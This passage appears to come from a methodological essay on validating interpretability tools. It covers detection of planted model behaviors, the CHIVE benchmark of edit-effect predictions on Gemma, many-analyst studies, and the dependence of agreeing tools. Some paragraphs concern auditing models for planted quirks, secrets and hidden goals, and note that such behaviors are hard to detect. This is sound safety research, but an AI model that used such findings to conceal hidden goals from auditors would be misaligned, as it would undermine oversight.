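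A tool's success on a planted behavior depends partly on the recipe, which the analyst chooses. The ranking of the recipes changed with the quirk, the base model and the interpretability tool. Because these factors interact, a result for one combination may not hold for another. All the models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers expect that behaviors acquired earlier in training would be even harder to detect.

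### Predictions compared with a reader who has only the text

*CHIVE*, the method that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their crossed test, avoids planted behaviors. It has four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses from the target model to each of many prompts, mostly from real users, and have a language model flag unexpected behavior.
2. Have an agent edit the prompt, sample 30 new responses and measure how often the behavior still occurs.
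3. Turn the edits into claims that a given edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. For a clear answer, keep only edits that changed it by at least 50 points (true claims) or at most 15 (false claims).
4. Ask another language model, the predictor, how likely each claim is to be true. It sees the original conversation and may also use an interpretability tool.

In one case, the target model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although the function could return numbers above "max". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30 responses.

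The table shows the AUC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Text only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor. Without the text-only column, an AUC of about 0.81 would look like good evidence that the tools explain the model's behavior. The NLA lowered Gemini's score by 0.139 but Opus's by only 0.006, so its effect depended on the predictor. A researcher who used only Gemini would conclude that the NLA's descriptions hurt prediction, and one who used only Opus would conclude that they make almost no difference.

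The tools did affect the predictions. With the NLA, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one conversation, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. It had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its probability that the default setting mattered from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the setting eliminated the behavior.

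These results contrast with the tools' success on planted secrets. A secret word stands out in a description because it appears nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and the predictor needs information about how it is connected to the behavior. That connection was explicit in NLA descriptions for only 3 of 479 true claims. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues limited the tools to reading activations because an intervention could amount to running the experiment. Their result therefore doesn't apply to methods that intervene.

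The text-only reader should be strong. Qwen3-8B judged facts about authors and books more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text, but Bazzani and Mossing found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions may have partly made up for Qwen's weakness as a reader.

Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar check to the best-known NLA case study, in which Claude answered English messages in Russian because of badly translated training data. They described the behavior to two older Claude models without giving the cause. One model included the right explanation in its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and the other did so in 6 of 10. The researchers knew the cause when they wrote their description, which may have made it easier to guess. The NLA's descriptions could still help an investigator decide which guess is right, but the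 investigator would not have needed them to think of the right explanation.

### Independent teams with the same data

Researchers also vary the prior when they give the same data to many teams. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020), the largest such study of brain imaging, gave 70 teams fMRI recordings of 108 people. Each team used its usual methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams used the same sequence of steps.

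The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one hypothesis, about 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, and the most that could disagree is 50%. The teams' maps of brain activity were often more similar than their conclusions. But when the researchers applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, the results still varied about as much.

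*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports on 71 teams whose results ranged from significantly negative to significantly positive. Neither the researchers' competence nor their earlier opinion was significantly related to their results, so lack of skill doesn't necessarily explain such differences.

Agreement between analysts can also be ambiguous. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 analyses of recordings from another brain-imaging method agreed most on hypotheses that earlier literature strongly supported. The predicted effects may be easier to detect, or the teams may have expected them and made their analysis choices accordingly.

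AI agents make such studies cheaper and let researchers partly control the prior. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied the agents' base models and the personas in their instructions. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the agents' conclusions differed about as much as those of human teams. Changing the model or persona shifted the conclusions even among analyses that passed a check for sound methods. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), 76% of human analyses and 86% of agent analyses concluded that soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agents' answers fell into two tight clusters, while the human answers were more evenly spread.

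The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a blind auditing game that Szablewski and colleagues describe, in which several teams investigated a model and identified the goal planted in it. The game tested whether teams could find a known answer, so it doesn't show how much they would disagree about an ordinary feature. Smaller reanalyses suggest they would sometimes disagree. Earlier researchers had labeled one component of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked the component on 150 texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

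A many-analyst study of interpretability could also give each team a trained network and a null model without revealing which was which. The results would fill in the two-by-two table using real differences between analysts' priors.

### When two tools agree

Suppose two tools each give the label "animal" to 80% of true animal features and 20% of other features. An "animal" label from one tool then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4. If the tools err independently, "animal" labels from both have a combined ratio of 4 × 4, or 16. If the second tool always copies the first, the ratio remains 4.

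| Relationship between the tools | Both answer "animal" for an animal feature | Both answer "animal" for another feature | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "animal" from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.94 |
| Second copies first half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Second always copies first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |

Even partial copying removes most of the benefit. Two language models that learned from the same captions or papers can make the same mistakes without copying each other directly. Haklay and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare Claude's explanations with the published ones, but GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit from the name task, so its approval was not an independent check. Khan and colleagues used two language models as judges and kept the lower score, which protects against one lenient judge but not against an error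 that both make.

Results from different tools can also be dependent because the tools use the same evidence. Karvonen and colleagues counted clues in NLA descriptions that supported a claim about Gemma. The clues alone predicted whether the claim was true better than chance (AUC 0.60), but adding them to the text-only prediction, which had an AUC of 0.77 on those claims, improved it by only 0.001. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues adjusted for the same problem when they combined the teams' brain maps, which all came from the same recordings.

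Researchers can estimate how dependent the tools' errors are by testing both tools on features with known meanings. If each tool wrongly labels 20% of non-animal features "animal", independent errors would coincide on 4% of those features. If the errors coincide on 15% instead, the likelihood ratio for agreement on "animal" is at most 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3, because both tools are right about at most 80% of the animal features.
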